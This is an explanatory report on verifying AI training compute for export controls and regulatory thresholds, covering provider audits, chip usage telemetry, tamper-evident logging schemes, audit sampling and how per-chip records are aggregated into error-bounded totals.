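Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose using these records to estimate each customer's compute, to help enforce export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces those controls, might let a foreign cloud company buy American chips on condition that it supplies no more than a set amount of compute to certain customers. A "compute provisioning audit" would check whether the company had kept to the limit.

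The method draws on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argued that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. According to Ansari, Heim and colleagues rated the collection of such data "highly feasible", because providers already use it for billing, improving their services and detecting fraud. The audit has four steps:

1. The provider gathers its cluster allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, with readings of utilization or power if it has them.
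2. It works out each customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips, the active seconds, the peak rate and the utilization. If it has not measured utilization, it can apply a default figure to the billed hours or estimate the compute from power use.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the total against the hours billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports every customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor, with supporting records.

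Avellar and Grunewald think a regulator could put this in place within about a year. Because it is fairly intrusive, they would limit it to customers above a certain number of GPU-hours in places with a high risk of prohibited uses.

The choice of utilization in the second step can decide the result. The customer with 512 machines held 4,096 H100s for 60 days. At the peak rate for 16-bit numbers, 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have done:

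4,096 × (60 × 86,400) × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

Suppose the chips' counters show an average utilization of 52% over the whole rental. The table compares the resulting estimate with what the provider would report if it had no measurement:

| Utilization | Estimated compute |
|---|---|
| 25%, the average in Pedersen and colleagues' 608 jobs | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| 40%, a plausible default | 8.4 × 10^24 |
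| 52%, measured | 1.09 × 10^25 |
| 100%, the ceiling | 2.1 × 10^25 |

With either of the lower assumptions, the customer appears to be below the European threshold of 10^25, although the measured figure is above it.

Even a correct utilization figure gives the wrong total if the provider multiplies it by the wrong length of time. If the 52% were an average over only the 54 days when jobs ran, and the chips were idle for the other six, the true total would be 9.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The provider therefore has to record the period that each utilization figure covers.

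The check in the third step would not catch either mistake. Comparing the jobs with the billed hours can reveal a job the provider left out or invented, but billed hours don't measure utilization. The provider also carries out every step itself. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their proposals depend to some degree on trusting the companies that supply the documents.

A regulator could reduce the damage by setting the default high. A 40% default gives an efficient customer a reason to leave its utilization unmeasured. A default of 60%, the top of the usual range for language models, would put this customer's estimated compute at 1.26 × 10^25. A less efficient customer would want the provider to measure its utilization.

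### A limit on capacity

Allocation records are much better suited to a rule that limits how many chips a customer can use at once. The United States adopted such a rule in November 2026. That July, according to Avellar and Grunewald, export controls did not directly cover cloud access.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing capacity to companies based in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", the export-control score based on a chip's peak rate and number of bits. An H100 scores about 15,840, so the limit is about 758 H100s:

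12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. It also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, so operators will have to keep track of which customers are using which chips. Allocation logs can show how many chips each customer held on any day, regardless of utilization or number format. Establishing who owns each customer is harder, because the rule also covers subsidiaries of companies based in those countries.

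A limit on capacity doesn't limit the total computation a customer can do over time. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would do about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, so a customer who stayed within the limit could still pass the European threshold in a little under 13 months.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet software, which collects readings from many machines in one place, could provide the measured utilization that an audit needs. Nvidia announced such software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping GPUs healthy and well used. It now calls the service Fleet Intelligence and offers it for free.

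The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each machine. As Nvidia describes it, the agent gathers readings from DCGM and another monitoring tool, GPUd, and streams them to Nvidia's cloud service. The readings cover utilization, memory bandwidth, power, temperature, errors, and the links between GPUs. The agent cannot change the machine's settings. Customers view the results on a web portal, grouped by site, and can download reports on their inventory and its history.

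The service works with any scheduler and collects data by machine, so it can show how busy a machine was at a given time but not necessarily whose job was running. A scheduler log identifies the job but may not show how busy the machine was. An auditor who matched the two records by machine and time could calculate each job's average utilization. To estimate operations well, the auditor would need DCGM's matrix-unit readings.

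Fleet Intelligence can also check that a GPU is genuine. Once a day, or on request, the GPU produces an attestation of its firmware and configuration, and a separate Nvidia service checks it against the expected values. This works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so Fleet Intelligence provides readings from an H100 without this check.

The attestation covers the chip's state, but Nvidia does not describe any similar protection for the usage readings. An operator could therefore pass the daily check and still alter the utilization figures. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it sends. A dishonest customer could modify that code to send false numbers, unless the verifier can check which program is running.

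The service has one advantage over a log that stays on the operator's machines. Nvidia receives the readings as they are made, so an operator who decides months later to hide a run cannot do so just by editing its own copy. But a verifier would need access to Nvidia's copy, not just the reports that the customer downloads.

Nvidia's interest in the software has shifted towards export controls. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported on 12 November that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia had confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

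When Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require specialist AI cloud companies abroad to use Fleet Intelligence, the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one very large training cluster can contain. The requirement does not apply to American companies, so several of the developers most likely to cross a compute threshold can still decline to use the software.

### Whose records can a verifier believe?

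A bill for cloud computing is fairly trustworthy because the customer will object to paying for hours it did not use, and the provider loses money if it leaves hours out. Financial auditors also have reason to compare the provider's invoices with its income. These checks don't help if both companies want to hide the work, because they could agree on a false description of the machines and pay the difference in price through another contract.

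The largest customers' bills may contain the least detail. A developer might rent a whole cluster for several years at a fixed monthly price and run its own scheduler on it. The invoice would then show only that the developer rented the cluster, and the job records would be on machines the developer controls.

A company that owns its data centre has no cloud bill. Its own staff keep the scheduler log and can edit or delete entries, and no paying customer will complain if the log is wrong. The company's accounts can still help establish how many chips it bought, since they can be checked against the sellers' records. A verifier can then use the number of chips to calculate an upper limit on total compute.

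Paper records of chips need physical checks too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works. Signed evidence like Fleet Intelligence's would make this trick harder, because a replica has no genuine chip to produce the signature.

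If the customer in the example split its work equally among three providers, each would record about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. If the first warning were set at half the European threshold, none of the three would issue one.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information about their customers, much as American banks can share signs of fraud or money laundering. To recognize a customer that uses several company names, providers would need to know who ultimately owns each company. The customer's total compute across providers would still be only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, since the customer may have used each provider for a separate project.

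### Usage reports for mainframes

IBM has long asked customers to measure their own use of mainframes, the large computers that banks and airlines run in their own buildings to process transactions. IBM charges for much of its mainframe software according to how heavily the customer uses the machine. The operating system writes usage records as it runs. Each month, the customer processes these records with IBM's Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool and sends IBM the result.

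IBM's traditional charge is based on the month's highest average use over any four hours, measured in IBM's own units of processor work, so it depends on a rate, as the American cloud rule does. In 2019 IBM introduced an alternative based on total use over a longer period, which is closer to a limit on a training run's total compute.

IBM's position is stronger than a regulator's would be, because it writes both the operating system that produces the records and the tool that reads them. Its customers also risk only a larger bill, while an AI developer might be hiding a model that the law forbids. But a regulator could easily adapt IBM's rule that a customer who does not submit a report can be charged for the machine's full capacity. The regulator could count unmeasured chips at their peak rate, and so assign 2.1 × 10^25 operations to the customer with 4,096 H100s until that customer produced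 a reliable measurement.

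## How can a usage log be made to show tampering, and how would auditors read it?

A usage record may sit on the operator's disks for months before an auditor reads it, and the operator may have an incentive to change it before then. Cryptography can ensure that the auditor notices tampering, though it cannot stop the operator from altering or deleting the files. Computer scientists have had methods for making tampering detectable since the 1990s.

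Suppose a protected part of a chip makes one log entry a minute, giving the number of matrix operations the chip performed in that minute. The operator controls everything else, including the disks that hold the log. Between 08:00 and 08:04 the chip makes four entries, E1 to E4, each showing 2.4 × 10^16 operations. The operator later wants to make the third minute look idle.

### Signatures and hash chains

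The chip can sign each entry with a key held in its hardware. If the operator then changes E3 to zero, the signature no longer matches. But each signature covers only one entry, so an operator who extracted the key could sign a false E3 without having to change anything else in the log.

A hash chain ties the entries together. Each link is a hash of the previous link and the new entry:

C1 = H(E1)

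C2 = H(C1, E2)

C3 = H(C2, E3)

C4 = H(C3, E4)

Changing E3 changes C3, which changes C4 and every later link. An auditor who received C4 at 08:04 can recalculate the chain and find that the new C4 doesn't match the one received.

An auditor who kept no copy of the links would find no fault, because the operator could recalculate all the links after an altered entry. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening the work of AI agents that design DNA, acknowledges that anyone who controls both its log and the program that checks it can rewrite the chain from any point. The latest link therefore has to be stored somewhere the operator cannot reach. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in its cloud. CloudTrail's hashes are good evidence only for people who trust Amazon, so they would not settle a dispute in which Amazon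 was a party.

### Erasing old keys

A stolen key is less useful if the chip keeps changing it. In a scheme from 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, have the logging machine share a first secret key, A1, with a computer that the verifier trusts. Applied to a chip, the scheme has three steps for each entry:

1. The chip adds the entry to the chain, which gives C1.
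2. It uses A1 to calculate a tag, Z1, for C1. Only someone who knows A1 can calculate the right tag.
3. It hashes A1 to get the next key, A2, and permanently erases A1.

Because nobody can reverse a hash, someone who breaks into the chip just after it records E3 will find A4 but cannot recover A1, A2 or A3. The intruder can forge E4 and everything after it, but cannot make a valid tag for an altered E3.

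The auditor has to check every tag. If the auditor checked only the last one, the intruder could change E3, recalculate C3 and C4, and use A4 to make a valid Z4, and no one would notice that Z3 no longer matched C3. Ma and Tsudik describe this weakness in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. To check all the tags, the auditor has to derive the keys one after another from the first. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) counts this as a practical drawback, but a year of one-minute entries needs only about half a million hashes, which takes an ordinary computer about a second.

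A more serious problem for a treaty is that the verifier also knows A1, and could use it to forge entries and accuse the operator. A state under inspection would object to this, although a bank checking its own machines would not. Jason Holt later adapted the scheme to use digital signatures, which a verifier can check but not create.

Erasing keys protects only the entries logged before a compromise. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an attacker controls the machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants. An operator who extracts the key on the first day can forge everything from then on, so the chip still needs physical protection. The scheme limits the damage when that protection fails.

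### Proving one entry without the rest

To check E3 against a later link, an auditor needs every entry in between. A chip that logs one entry a minute produces 525,600 entries a year, so checking a randomly chosen entry against the year's last link would require about 263,000 entries on average. At 100 bytes each, the auditor would need about 26 MB of entries to check one minute of one chip's usage.

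Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a Merkle tree instead, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. For the four entries:

h1 = H(E1), h2 = H(E2), h3 = H(E3), h4 = H(E4)

h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

To prove that E3 is in the log, the operator supplies E3 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h4 and h12. The auditor hashes E3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, E3 is the original entry. A proof takes two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A year's log has slightly more than 2^19 entries, so a proof needs up to 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, which held 80 million events, a proof took about 3 KB, while a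 hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

The auditor also needs to know that the current log still contains the earlier one. Suppose the auditor received the root h12 at 08:02, when the log held only two entries. At 08:04 the operator sends the new root together with h34. The auditor combines h12 with h34 and checks that the result equals the new root. If the operator had changed E1 or E2 after 08:02, the result would not match. This is called a consistency proof, and for a year's log it is about as small as an inclusion proof.

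The web already depends on logs of this kind. Certificate authorities issue the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) sets out a standard for recording these certificates in public Merkle trees, so that anyone can spot any that an authority should not have issued. Because usage records are commercially sensitive, a chip's operator would instead have to hand over only the Merkle roots regularly and keep the entries until an auditor asked for them.

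These methods reveal tampering only if someone checks the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular root can safely tamper with the entries under it.

### Outside witnesses

An operator could keep two logs that are identical up to E2 and then differ. It could show the true log to the customer paying for the computation and the other, in which E3 is zero, to the regulator. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency proof. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains that readers cannot detect such a split on their own, because they need to know which roots other readers have received.

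The paper's solution is a witness, an outside party that stores the latest root it has accepted. When the operator sends a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs the root, without needing to see any entries. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If a valid root needs signatures from five of seven witnesses, any two groups of five share at least three members. The operator could therefore get two conflicting roots accepted only if at least three dishonest witnesses signed both. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) applied the same principle to more than 3,000 witnesses, where even 1,000 working together could not rewrite the log's history.

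Witnesses matter more for a treaty with many members, where each state might otherwise receive a different log, than for a single regulator that receives every root directly. They also protect an honest operator, because the verifier cannot later produce a different root and claim that the operator sent it.

Schneier and Kelsey suggested a less demanding addition, in which machines regularly record the latest links of one another's chains. To rewrite one chip's log, an operator would then also have to rewrite the log of every chip that had recorded its links. But one operator may own all the chips in a cluster, so this only makes tampering more laborious and does not replace a witness outside the company.

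### Deleted endings and restored memory

If an auditor last received a root at 08:02, the operator could delete E3 and E4 and claim the chip was off. The two remaining entries would still form a valid log. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. One defence is a heartbeat, an entry made at fixed intervals even when the chip is idle. Ma and Tsudik considered heartbeats wasteful for ordinary logs, which record events as they happen, but a meter would make an entry every minute anyway.

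Deleting entries is also not enough if the chip stays in use. The chip still holds the true state of the log, so its next entry will follow from E4 and reveal the gap. To hide the deletion, the operator also has to restore the chip's own memory to its state at 08:02. The operator could then leave the chip idle for two minutes and obtain genuine tags for two false entries.

Such rollbacks are a known weakness of secure hardware. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) notes that the hardware protects a program only while it runs, so an attacker can replace the saved data with an older copy once the power is off. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on systems that store old tags unencrypted, in which the intruder deletes the latest entries and puts back a tag that matches the shortened log.

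The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can only go up. The chip raises the counter whenever it saves the state of its log, and stores the new value with that state. If someone restores an older copy, the value stored in it will be lower than the counter's. *CRISP* (2024), which uses such counters to protect cloud software, warns that the ones in common security chips are slow and wear out quickly. The hourly saves that O'Gara and colleagues suggest for on-chip meters would put little strain on these counters. The meter would also need their capacitor, because a power cut between the two writes would look like a rollback.

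After detecting a rollback, the chip may be unable to recover its log. *Rollbaccine* (2025) describes this as turning the rollback into a denial-of-service attack. That would be a serious fault in a bank's database, but it is much less of a problem for a meter, because a chip that stops running cannot do hidden work.

### Wrong clocks and missing entries

An operator might slow a chip's clock so that two hours of work appear to take one. This would hide the second hour from a verifier who counts chip-hours or missing heartbeats, though it would not change the running total of operations. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a requirement for their design.

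The verifier can check a chip's clock from outside. At 08:00 it sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip includes in its next entry. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the chip must have made that entry after 08:00. If the verifier or a witness receives the new root at 10:00, the chip must have made every entry under that root before 10:00. A chip that logs once a minute will have added about 120 entries in between if its clock is accurate, but only about 60 if its clock runs at half speed. The check doesn't show when the chip made each entry within those two hours, so a chip needs a better clock if it reports rarely.

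A chip might also keep working after its log stops. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), which concerns software that approves the actions of AI agents, notes that a tamper-evident log protects only recorded events, so a verifier has nothing to check if an event was never stored. It proposes withholding approval until the record is safely stored. A chip could similarly refuse to start the next minute's work until it had saved the last minute's entry. One version of Shavit's design goes further by preventing the chip from resuming until a server that the verifier trusts has acknowledged the chip's hash.

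Making chips wait for each acknowledgement would be hard to combine with training. Suppose each acknowledgement takes 50 milliseconds and each chip needs one a minute. If 10,000 chips in the same job all wait at the same moment, they lose less than 0.1% of their time. If each waits at a different moment, the pauses add up to 500 seconds for every minute of work, and the job will hardly progress. A more practical rule would let chips run for some hours without an acknowledgement before making them stop.

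Entries will also go missing for innocent reasons. At the rate that Erben and colleagues give for 100,000 GPUs, about one hardware failure every half hour, there would be 48 a day. Suppose that each failure silences one chip for an hour, and that the verifier counts the missing hour at a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Over a year, that would add:

48 × 365 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 6.3 × 10^22 operations

This is less than 1% of the European threshold, so a strict rule for missing entries would cost an honest operator little.

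### False data at the source

No log can correct a reading that was false when the chip recorded it. If an operator interferes with the counter so that a busy minute reads as zero, the chip will sign the zero, add it to the tree and send a valid root to the witnesses. Kelsey warned, in a message that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs work only if the machine records accurate data when it writes them. Some people have cheated truck recorders in much the same way, by interfering with the sensor rather than the stored record.

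The verifier needs evidence from outside the log. A current probe like the one Kimpson tested could show that a supposedly idle chip was working. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) proposes having a second physical device reproduce the results of repeatable measurements. A verifier could rerun a sample of the declared computation this way, but that would not reveal undeclared jobs.

### How much data would there be?

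A 100-byte entry can hold the chip's identity, the time and a running total for each number format. One entry a minute comes to 144 KB a day for each chip. A log of every program the chip runs would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a chip might run ten programs a second and that each might take 1 KB to describe, for a total of 10 KB per second.

| Record | One chip, one day | 100,000 chips, one day | 100,000 chips, one year |
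|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-byte entry every minute | 144 KB | 14.4 GB | 5.3 TB |
| The same, with a chain link and tag stored beside each entry | 236 KB | 23.6 GB | 8.6 TB |
| Every program, at 10 KB per second | 864 MB | 86 TB | 31.5 PB |
| A copy of 80 GB of memory every ten days | 8 GB on average | 800 TB | 292 PB |

A year of one-minute entries for 100,000 chips would fit on a single large hard drive. Cankaya and colleagues put the price of a 28-terabyte drive at about €500 in early 2026. At that price, drives for a year's program logs would cost about €560,000, and drives for the memory copies about €5.2 million. The chips themselves would cost far more, about $3 billion at the price per H100 implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate. The estimate for program logs could be far too low, however, because a job that ran 1,000 short programs a second would produce 100 times as much data.

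Logging speed may be a bigger problem than storage. Zhao and colleagues tested systems that log programs' requests to the operating system. Under heavy load, existing systems lost between 31% and 98% of their records, while a new design lost almost none. An auditor could easily mistake such losses for tampering, or accept tampering as an ordinary loss. A one-minute total is much safer because the counter keeps counting operations even if the chip writes an entry late.

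### Hashes on the chip, data with the operator

The operator can store the log entries on ordinary disks instead of on the chip. To add an entry to a Merkle tree, the chip needs at most one earlier hash for each level. The hashes for twenty levels take up 640 bytes, so they would fit in about 1 KB along with a key and a counter value. If the operator alters a stored entry, the entries will no longer produce the root that the chip signed.

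The same division works for larger records, such as the memory snapshots in Shavit's design. At one snapshot every ten days, a chip would accumulate a little over 1 KB of hashes in a year.

A hash cannot restore data that the operator has lost, or says it has lost. The rules would therefore have to make the operator responsible for keeping copies, and treat missing data as unfavourably as missing entries.

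A hash can also reveal a short record to someone who can guess most of its contents. An inclusion proof for E3 contains h4, the hash of the next minute's entry. If the verifier can predict everything in that entry except the operation count, it can hash every possible count until one matches. A chip with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s can do at most 6 × 10^16 operations in a minute, which limits the number of counts to try. Cankaya and colleagues consider a similar attack on the output of language models, using a Bitcoin-mining chip that calculates 2 × 10^14 hashes per second. At that speed, trying every count would take five minutes. They expect a chip built for longer inputs to be 10 to 100 times slower, but the search would still take only hours. The metered chip can prevent this attack by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

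### Getting the records to an auditor

Remote upload is the simplest way for auditors to read the logs. If each chip sent a signed root of about 200 bytes once a day, 100,000 chips would send 20 MB a day. Uploading all their one-minute entries would take an average of 1.3 megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream. The program logs would need about 1 gigabyte per second, so they would probably stay at the data centre.

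The interval between uploads determines how much of the log an operator can change after a break-in. Schneier and Kelsey describe it as a setting that the designer can adjust. If the chip sends its root every hour, someone who steals its key can rewrite at most the last hour of the log. If the chip also erases old keys, as described earlier, the entries made in that hour before the theft are protected too.

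Some operators will not connect their chips to the outside world. An inspector could then read the hashes from the chips on site, as in Shavit's design. Schneier and Kelsey describe an offline version of their scheme in which couriers carry the messages on diskettes, and another in which someone reads a short hash over the telephone. A secure data centre could send out one root a day on paper, which would also assure the operator that nothing else was leaving the building.

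Inspectors would still need to examine some chips in person, because an operator with unlimited physical access may be able to defeat the signatures. Shavit suggests that operators who do not want inspectors in their buildings could send the selected servers to a neutral site after removing the storage drives. He also warns that an operator might run old firmware without the logging function and install the approved version just before an inspection. To prevent this, chips would have to attest to their firmware well before anyone knows which chips the inspectors will choose.

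The auditor does not need to read all the logs immediately. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the operator could keep detailed logs on site and release them only after an incident, like the "black box" of an aircraft. Alternatively, regulators could get access after a fixed delay, when the developer's methods are less sensitive. The operator cannot use the delay to alter the logs if the verifier already has the roots. But a long delay postpones detection, and the developer could release the model before anyone reads its records.

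### Retention and replacement

The operator has to keep the entries for at least the length of the longest training run plus the time an auditor needs to request them. Keeping them longer would let auditors re-examine old logs whenever better tools for recognizing disguised work become available, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. An operator that fears discovery would then have to worry about future detection methods as well as current ones.

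An operator can delete old entries and still leave the log verifiable. Crosby and Wallach extended their tree so that each branch also carries a summary of the entries below it, such as their largest value. Suppose the rules allow an operator to discard minutes in which a chip was almost idle. After a month of such minutes, the operator could delete all 43,200 entries and keep a few hashes and maximum values. An auditor could still confirm that none of the deleted entries recorded a busy minute. The parties have to choose the type of summary before the log begins, because the hashes include it.

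A replacement chip needs a new log, and the verifier has to know that the log exists. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a machine registers each new log with the trusted computer before using it, so an operator cannot delete the whole log and claim there never was one. To close a log, the machine writes a final entry and then erases its key. If an operator retires a working chip, the auditor should find this entry in the chip's log.

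If a chip breaks suddenly, the verifier will have the last root it received from the chip, and the operator should have the entries up to the failure, but any hashes that existed only on the chip may be lost. An operator could exploit this by destroying chips that hold incriminating evidence. The rules could require operators to keep failed chips for inspection, and the verifier could look for owners whose chips fail unusually often or just before an audit.

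### How many records to check

With one entry a minute, 100,000 chips make about 53 billion entries a year. An auditor can check a random sample, with the same arithmetic as for Shavit's chip inspections. If a fraction p of the entries are false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks when 0.1% of the records are false:

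1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 0.96

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the log, so 3,200 checks work as well for 53 billion entries as for 53 million. If each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the chips together can do at most 3.2 × 10^27 operations in a year. False entries for 0.1% of that time could hide 3.2 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold. The sample would therefore be large enough to find a hidden run that crossed the threshold, if each check can recognize a false entry.

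A single check would go as follows:

1. After receiving the roots, the verifier picks a chip and a minute at random. If the operator knew the choice any earlier, it could falsify only the other entries.
2. The operator supplies the entry, its inclusion proof and any detailed records from that minute. For 3,200 checks, the entries and proofs come to only about 2.4 MB.
3. The auditor recalculates the root, to confirm that nobody has changed the entry since the chip made it.
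4. The auditor compares the entry with other evidence, such as the scheduler's records, network traffic or readings from a current probe.

The formula's usefulness depends on the last step, because an entry that was false when the chip made it will pass the first three. If the comparison in the last step exposes only half of such entries, the effective value of p is 0.05%, and the chance of detection falls from 96% to 80%.

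The auditor also has to spread the sample over many chips. Suppose an operator has falsified every entry on 100 of its 100,000 chips, which is again 0.1% of the total. If the auditor picks 3,200 entries at random from the whole log, almost all will come from different chips, and the chance of finding a false entry is still 96%. If the auditor saves effort by taking 100 entries from each of 32 chips, that chance falls to 3%.

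## How do records from thousands of chips become one total?

After confirming that nobody has altered the logs, an auditor still has to combine the entries into a single total that a regulator can compare with a threshold. For a cluster of identical chips with complete records, this takes little more than multiplication and addition. Real clusters have broken chips, shared chips and runs that stop and restart, so the auditor can often establish only an upper and a lower limit on the total.

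### From log entries to a figure

Take an invented cluster of 10,000 identical chips in 1,250 servers. Each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and makes one log entry a minute. Over 32 days, the cluster makes 460.8 million entries, which the auditor processes in six steps:

1. **Authenticate the chips.** The auditor checks the signature on each log against a list of the cluster's 10,000 keys. Two different logs with the same key suggest that someone has copied it, and a key missing from the list suggests an undeclared chip.
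2. **Align the clocks.** The auditor estimates how far each chip's clock is from a common reference and corrects the times.
3. **Assign the entries to jobs.** The scheduler's records attribute 432 million entries, or 30 days of work by all the chips, to one training run. The rest went to small experiments and hardware tests.
4. **Convert the readings into operations.** In a typical entry from the training run, Tensor Activity is 50% and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, so utilization is 40%. One entry therefore represents 0.4 × 10^15 × 60, or 2.4 × 10^16 operations.
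5. **Add up the operations.** The total for the run is (432 × 10^6) × (2.4 × 10^16), or about 1.037 × 10^25.
6. **Attach an error range.** The total is only 3.7% above the European threshold, so the verdict depends on the size of the error.

Small clock errors add little to that range. They matter mainly when a job stops or starts, because one entry may then cover work for two jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, the invented run would stop about 86 times. Even if the auditor could not assign the entries for the minute of each stop and each restart to a job, those entries would make up only 0.4% of the total.

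### Random and shared errors

Suppose each chip's meter is typically wrong by 5%. Each chip did about 1.04 × 10^21 operations during the run, so the typical error is 5.2 × 10^19 operations per chip.

If the errors are independent, some chips read high and others read low, and most of the error cancels. The typical error of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of chips:

√10,000 × (5.2 × 10^19) = 5.2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.05% of the total

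If every chip is wrong in the same direction for the same reason, nothing cancels:

10,000 × (5.2 × 10^19) = 5.2 × 10^23 operations, or 5% of the total

With independent errors, the run clearly crossed the threshold. With a shared error of 5%, the true total could be anywhere from 0.99 × 10^25 to 1.09 × 10^25, and the auditor could not be sure. Real meters have errors of both types, which combine as follows:

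error of the total = √(individual error² ÷ number of chips + shared error²)

| Individual error of each meter | Error shared by all meters | Error of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | None | 0.05% |

Making every meter ten times as precise would barely change the result, so calibrating the chip model (measuring the shared error and correcting for it) is much more valuable.

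Errors in Nvidia's power sensors seem largely independent from card to card. Yang and colleagues found no clear pattern by model or manufacturer among the cards they tested, although they warn that the errors might not average out across many cards. Other errors, such as dividing by the wrong maximum clock speed, come from the chip's design or the auditor's formula and affect every chip alike, so they don't cancel out. Errors from tampering are also unlikely to cancel out, because an operator hiding work would lower all the readings.

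An auditor can measure the shared error on a sample of chips. To test operation counters, the chips can run matrix multiplications of known size. With individual errors of 5%, the average of 100 chips would typically be within 0.5% of the shared error, because 5% ÷ √100 = 0.5%. The auditor has to choose the chips at random, because otherwise the operator could offer the ones with the most accurate meters. Each chip model and number format needs its own calibration.

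Power sensors need an external meter as a reference, and accurate meters exist. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes tests on a server with four H100s, using a meter accurate to 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of its measuring range. Calibration can correct even poor sensors. *Accurate Calibration of Power Measurements from Internal Power Sensors on NVIDIA Jetson* (2023) found that the sensors in Nvidia's Jetson devices, small computers for use outside data centres, were highly inaccurate, but that calibration reduced their errors to at most 3%.

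### Missing and replaced chips

A gap in the log may do no harm if the meter keeps a running total. When a chip stops reporting for an hour, the auditor can work out how much it did in that time by subtracting the last total before the gap from the first one after it. The auditor loses only the timing of the work within that hour.

A chip that leaves no usable record is a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 chips leave none for the whole run. The other 9,900 chips did 1.026 × 10^25 operations, which is the lower limit on the total. For the upper limit, the auditor assumes the 100 chips ran at their peak rate throughout and gets 1.052 × 10^25. If those chips could have done 8-bit work at twice that rate, the upper limit rises to 1.078 × 10^25.

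This rule gives operators a good reason to keep their logs, because each missing minute counts as much as two and a half logged ones. But the rule is harsh when many records are missing. With 2,000 silent chips, the limits would be 8.3 × 10^24 and 1.35 × 10^25, and a company that had stayed below the threshold could not prove it. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem with assumptions about utilization and suggest using the best rate that operators achieve in practice instead of a large overestimate.

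The limits also cover only the chips on the auditor's list. Each undeclared chip could add as many as 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 30 days, and the auditor cannot tell from the logs how many such chips there are.

Operators also replace chips during a run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month training run on 9,600 GPUs at the Chinese company that created TikTok. The company's software resolved 143 incidents by removing machines and restarting the job. In 15 of these incidents, it couldn't tell which machine was at fault, so it removed a whole suspect group, typically eight machines. If it removed one machine in each of the other 128, it made about 248 replacements in a cluster of 1,200 machines.

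An auditor can add up the increase in each chip's running total between joining and leaving the job. Counting only the chips present at the end would miss the work of those that left earlier. If some chips' records are missing, the number of places in the job still sets an upper limit on the total. A job with 10,000 places cannot do more work than 10,000 chips running at their peak rate throughout, however many different chips fill those places.

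### Shared chips and mixed hardware

When several jobs share a chip, the chip's total covers all of them. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 chips also answered users' requests during the training run. Counting all of those 500 chips' work as training gives an upper limit of 1.037 × 10^25, and counting none of it gives a lower limit of 9.85 × 10^24. The threshold lies between the two, so the operator would need separate readings for each job to show that it had complied.

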